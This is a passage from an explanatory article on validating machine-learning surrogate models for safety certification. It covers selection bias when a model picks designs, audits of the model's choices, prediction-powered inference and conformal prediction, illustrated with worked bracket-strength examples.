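They describe a search with two candidates to show what can happen without the rule. In a version with numbers, bracket A would break at 90% of the required load and bracket B at 110%, but the model predicts 110% for A and 90% for B. A program records these predictions as if they were measurements, then queries the model again and gets the same numbers. After 100 rounds, it has 100 identical readings for each bracket, so the calculated uncertainty is tiny, and more rounds would make it smaller still. The program certifies A without anyone having tested a bracket.

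A company is unlikely to do this on purpose, but it could happen by accident if the company stored unlabeled simulated results in the same database as test results.

Read literally, the rule would also forbid practices that regulators already allow. Reactor owners rely on calculated fuel temperatures, and drug companies can clear an impurity with two computer predictions. Ma and Zhao's proof rules out treating a prediction as a measurement, but it doesn't rule out using predictions with errors estimated from real measurements.

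### Testing the designs the model picks

Measuring a random sample of designs can give a badly misleading estimate of those errors if the model will be used to choose among designs. Suppose the model seriously overrates one design in 1,000. A random sample of 100 would probably contain no such design, and the model would look excellent. But a manufacturer that searches 1,000 designs has a 63% chance of including at least one overrated design (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In the worst case, the model ranks an overrated design first whenever the search includes one.

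Ma and Zhao recommend repeating the search itself. In each round of their audit, engineers draw a new set of candidates, let the model choose one and measure only that one. Suppose each search covers 100 candidates and the regulator wants 95% confidence that the model overrates no more than 5% of its choices. If the audit finds no overrated designs, the number of measurements needed is:

- **Designs the model chose:** 59, by the same argument that gives 59 runs for a reactor code.
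- **Random designs:** 5,841, because the share of overrated designs has to be below about 0.05% to be safe in the worst case.

Random testing can also make a safe model look dangerous. Its errors may all be in poor designs that it would never choose.

No manufacturer will break 59 wings for this audit, but it is more realistic for brackets or fasteners, or for checking a surrogate against a simulation that experiments have already validated. The audit also assesses the model's choices as a group, so even after a perfect result, one choice in 20 could be overrated. If a part's failure could kill people, the manufacturer would still need to test the design it chose.

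Auditors could instead check whether the model overlooked a much better design. Ma and Zhao prove that this requires far more measurements, whatever form the audit takes. In one simulated example it took at least 5,990 measurements, compared with about 250 to check that the predicted values were accurate. This limit matters less to regulators, because overlooking a better design mainly hurts the manufacturer.

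### What happened with 432 fitted models

Ma and Zhao tested these ideas on three tasks for which they had the true result for every candidate. Two involved choosing settings for a machine-learning program, one from 1,152 combinations and the other from 576. The third used a public set of 15,625 neural-network designs with known accuracies. They fitted 432 models of six kinds, some to a representative sample and others only to candidates from the weaker half. The second group had to extrapolate towards the best candidates.

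For each model, they measured how far its choice from 100 candidates fell short of the best one available. They then checked which statistic best predicted that shortfall. The table gives the strength of each statistic's rank correlation with the shortfall, where 1 means the statistic puts the models in the right order.

| Task | Training data | R² | Audit, 120 rounds | Audit, many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
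| 1,152 settings | Representative | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 1,152 settings | Weaker half | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 576 settings | Representative | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 576 settings | Weaker half | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 15,625 networks | Representative | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 15,625 networks | Weaker half | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The last column is weaker evidence for the audit than it looks because, with enough rounds, the audit nearly measures the outcome it is supposed to predict, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge. The 120-round column is a fairer comparison, and the audit still beats R² in every row. But each round in this version of the audit takes two measurements, so 120 rounds require 240, and one of the tasks had only 576 candidates.

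Models that perform similarly in random tests can perform very differently when they select candidates. Two models with the same design and the same kind of training data overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of candidates in random tests. When each chose from 1,000 candidates, the first never chose an overrated one and the second always did. A good record with one fitted model is therefore weak evidence about another, even if the same team trained it in the same way.

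An approval based on an audit also has to expire when the model or the source of candidates changes. In another experiment, Ma and Zhao measured 120 of a model's choices and used the twelfth-lowest value as a lower limit. In theory, this guaranteed with 95% confidence that no more than 20% of later choices would fall below the limit. After the mix of candidates shifted towards weaker ones, as many as 27% fell below it. Repeating the audit brought the figure back below 20% in all 48 cases. Even 20% would be far too high for most safety decisions, and a stricter guarantee would require more measurements.

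None of the tasks involved a regulated product. Each measurement was a training run on a computer, which researchers can repeat thousands of times, and a bad choice harmed nobody. The candidates also came at random from a fixed list, whereas engineers usually change a design step by step in response to earlier results. The correlations may therefore be quite different for aircraft parts or reactor fuel. But the selection effect doesn't depend on the product, because it follows from choosing the highest of many uncertain numbers.

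### Adding predictions to measurements

Statisticians also have a way to use predictions in the final estimate without treating them as measurements. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small number of measurements with a large number of predictions. The simplest version estimates an average:

estimate = average prediction + average of (measured − predicted)

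The first average covers the items that nobody measured. The second covers the items that somebody did, and it corrects the model's bias.

Suppose a factory has made 10,100 brackets, and a network predicts each one's breaking load from a scan. Engineers choose 100 at random and break them. The average prediction for the other 10,000 is 204 kilonewtons. The 100 broken brackets were on average 2 kilonewtons weaker than predicted, so the estimated average for the batch is 202 kilonewtons.

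The 95% confidence interval extends on each side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(s_error² / n + s_pred² / N)

where n is the number of measurements, N the number of predictions, s_error the standard deviation of the prediction errors and s_pred that of the predictions. If s_error is 3 and s_pred is 9.5, this gives

1.96 × √(9/100 + 90.25/10,000) ≈ 0.62 kilonewtons

If the measured loads have a standard deviation of 10, the figure without the predictions would be 1.96 × 10/√100 = 1.96. Engineers would have to break about 1,010 brackets to get the same precision from measurements alone as they get with the predictions.

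Using only the predictions would give 204 ± 0.19 kilonewtons, a narrower interval but one centered 2 kilonewtons away from the corrected estimate. In every real example that Angelopoulos and colleagues tried, the interval based on predictions alone did not contain the true value.

The reduction in measurements varied a lot across their examples. They needed 316 measurements instead of 799 to detect a link between two features of proteins, and 764 instead of 900 in a study of gene activity. Extra predictions also stop helping fairly soon. In the bracket example, even an unlimited number would reduce the 0.62 only to 0.59, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 measurements.

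A poor model can make the interval wider. If the prediction errors had a standard deviation of 12, the bracket figure would be about 2.4, which is worse than ignoring the network. Later versions of the method solve this by multiplying every prediction by a weight, λ, which can be set to zero to ignore the model. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and with a suitable weight it is at least as precise as an estimate from the measurements alone.

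*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) also uses the model to decide which items are most worth measuring, then corrects for that choice in the calculation. A factory could break more of the brackets for which the network's prediction was least certain.

Drug trials seem well suited to these methods because their results are usually averages over patients. AIM-NASH, the AI system for liver biopsies, could score every biopsy while an expert panel scored a random subset from each treatment group. The correction would then account for bias relative to the panel's scores, even bias caused by the drug's effect on the tissue.

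### How a new design breaks the method

The basic method assumes that the measured and unmeasured items come from the same population. In the factory, random selection ensures this. If technicians break only brackets that already look weak, even the measurements alone will give the wrong average for the batch. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) add in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the model must be trained on data other than the measurements used to correct it. If engineers train the network on the same 100 brackets they later use to correct it, its errors look too small and the interval is too narrow.

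A new design isn't a random draw from the old ones. The network in the beam example was almost perfect on the old beams, so the average correction calculated from them would be close to zero. For the long, thin beam, the method could therefore give a sag that is far too small, with a very small uncertainty. This could happen even with correct arithmetic, because the correction and its uncertainty were estimated for a population that doesn't include the new beam.

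Angelopoulos and colleagues adapt the method to populations that differ in a known way. Suppose 20% of the tested brackets were thick and 80% thin, but in a new batch 60% are thick and 40% thin. Engineers can weight each thick bracket's error by 3 (60/20) and each thin one's by 0.5 (40/80). This works if thickness is the only relevant difference between the batches and affects strength the same way in both. It can't work for a shape that nobody has tested, because there are no errors to reweight. It could also fail for a new alloy, because a bracket of the same thickness might have a different strength.

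An accurate average may not be enough for a regulator, because a batch with a high average strength can still contain dangerously weak brackets. The method can also estimate quantiles, such as the load that 95% of the brackets would survive. A quantile is closer to what a safety rule would require, but it still describes the batch rather than a particular bracket.

### Error ranges for a single prediction

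Conformal prediction gives a range for one item. Suppose engineers have tested 99 designs that the model did not learn from, and they list the sizes of its errors from smallest to largest. If a new design comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places on the list once it is added, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th error on the original list. If that 90th error is 4 points, the range is the prediction plus or minus 4. The method works without assumptions about how the model works internally, which makes it attractive for neural networks.

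Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) stress in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* that the 90% is an average over many designs and doesn't apply separately to each one. If a tenth of the designs were of an unusual type, the range could be wrong for every design of that type and right for all the others.

The argument also fails if the model helped to choose the new design, because that design is then not comparable with the 99 in the list. For this case, Fannjiang and colleagues give more weight to tested designs that resemble those the search favours, which requires knowing how likely the search was to propose each design. A computer program that samples designs at random can supply those probabilities, but an engineer who adjusts a drawing by judgement can't.

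*Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Choi, 2026) reports an artificial test with a deliberately optimistic model. The ordinary method should have given a valid lower limit for 90% of the chosen designs but did so for only 41.6%. A weighted version gave valid limits for 99% and approved about one design in six. However, Choi gave the program the exact setting that had produced the candidates. When the program had to estimate the setting from the data, most of the limits were too low to be useful. The guarantee also covers a new candidate before selection, and doesn't limit the share of approved designs that turn out to be bad.

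Ma and Zhao found a similar failure of the ordinary method in their own tasks. With 120 measurements and a permitted error rate of 20%, the method was wrong for 12% to 23% of random candidates, about as intended, but for up to 99% of the candidates the models chose. Limits based on an audit of the models' choices were wrong for at most 15%. Ma and Zhao recommend newer conformal methods that account for selection, when their assumptions hold.

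Choi's method usefully gives no limit if a candidate is too different from the tested designs. This would probably be the usual result for the first design of its kind, and the manufacturer would then have to run the physical test.
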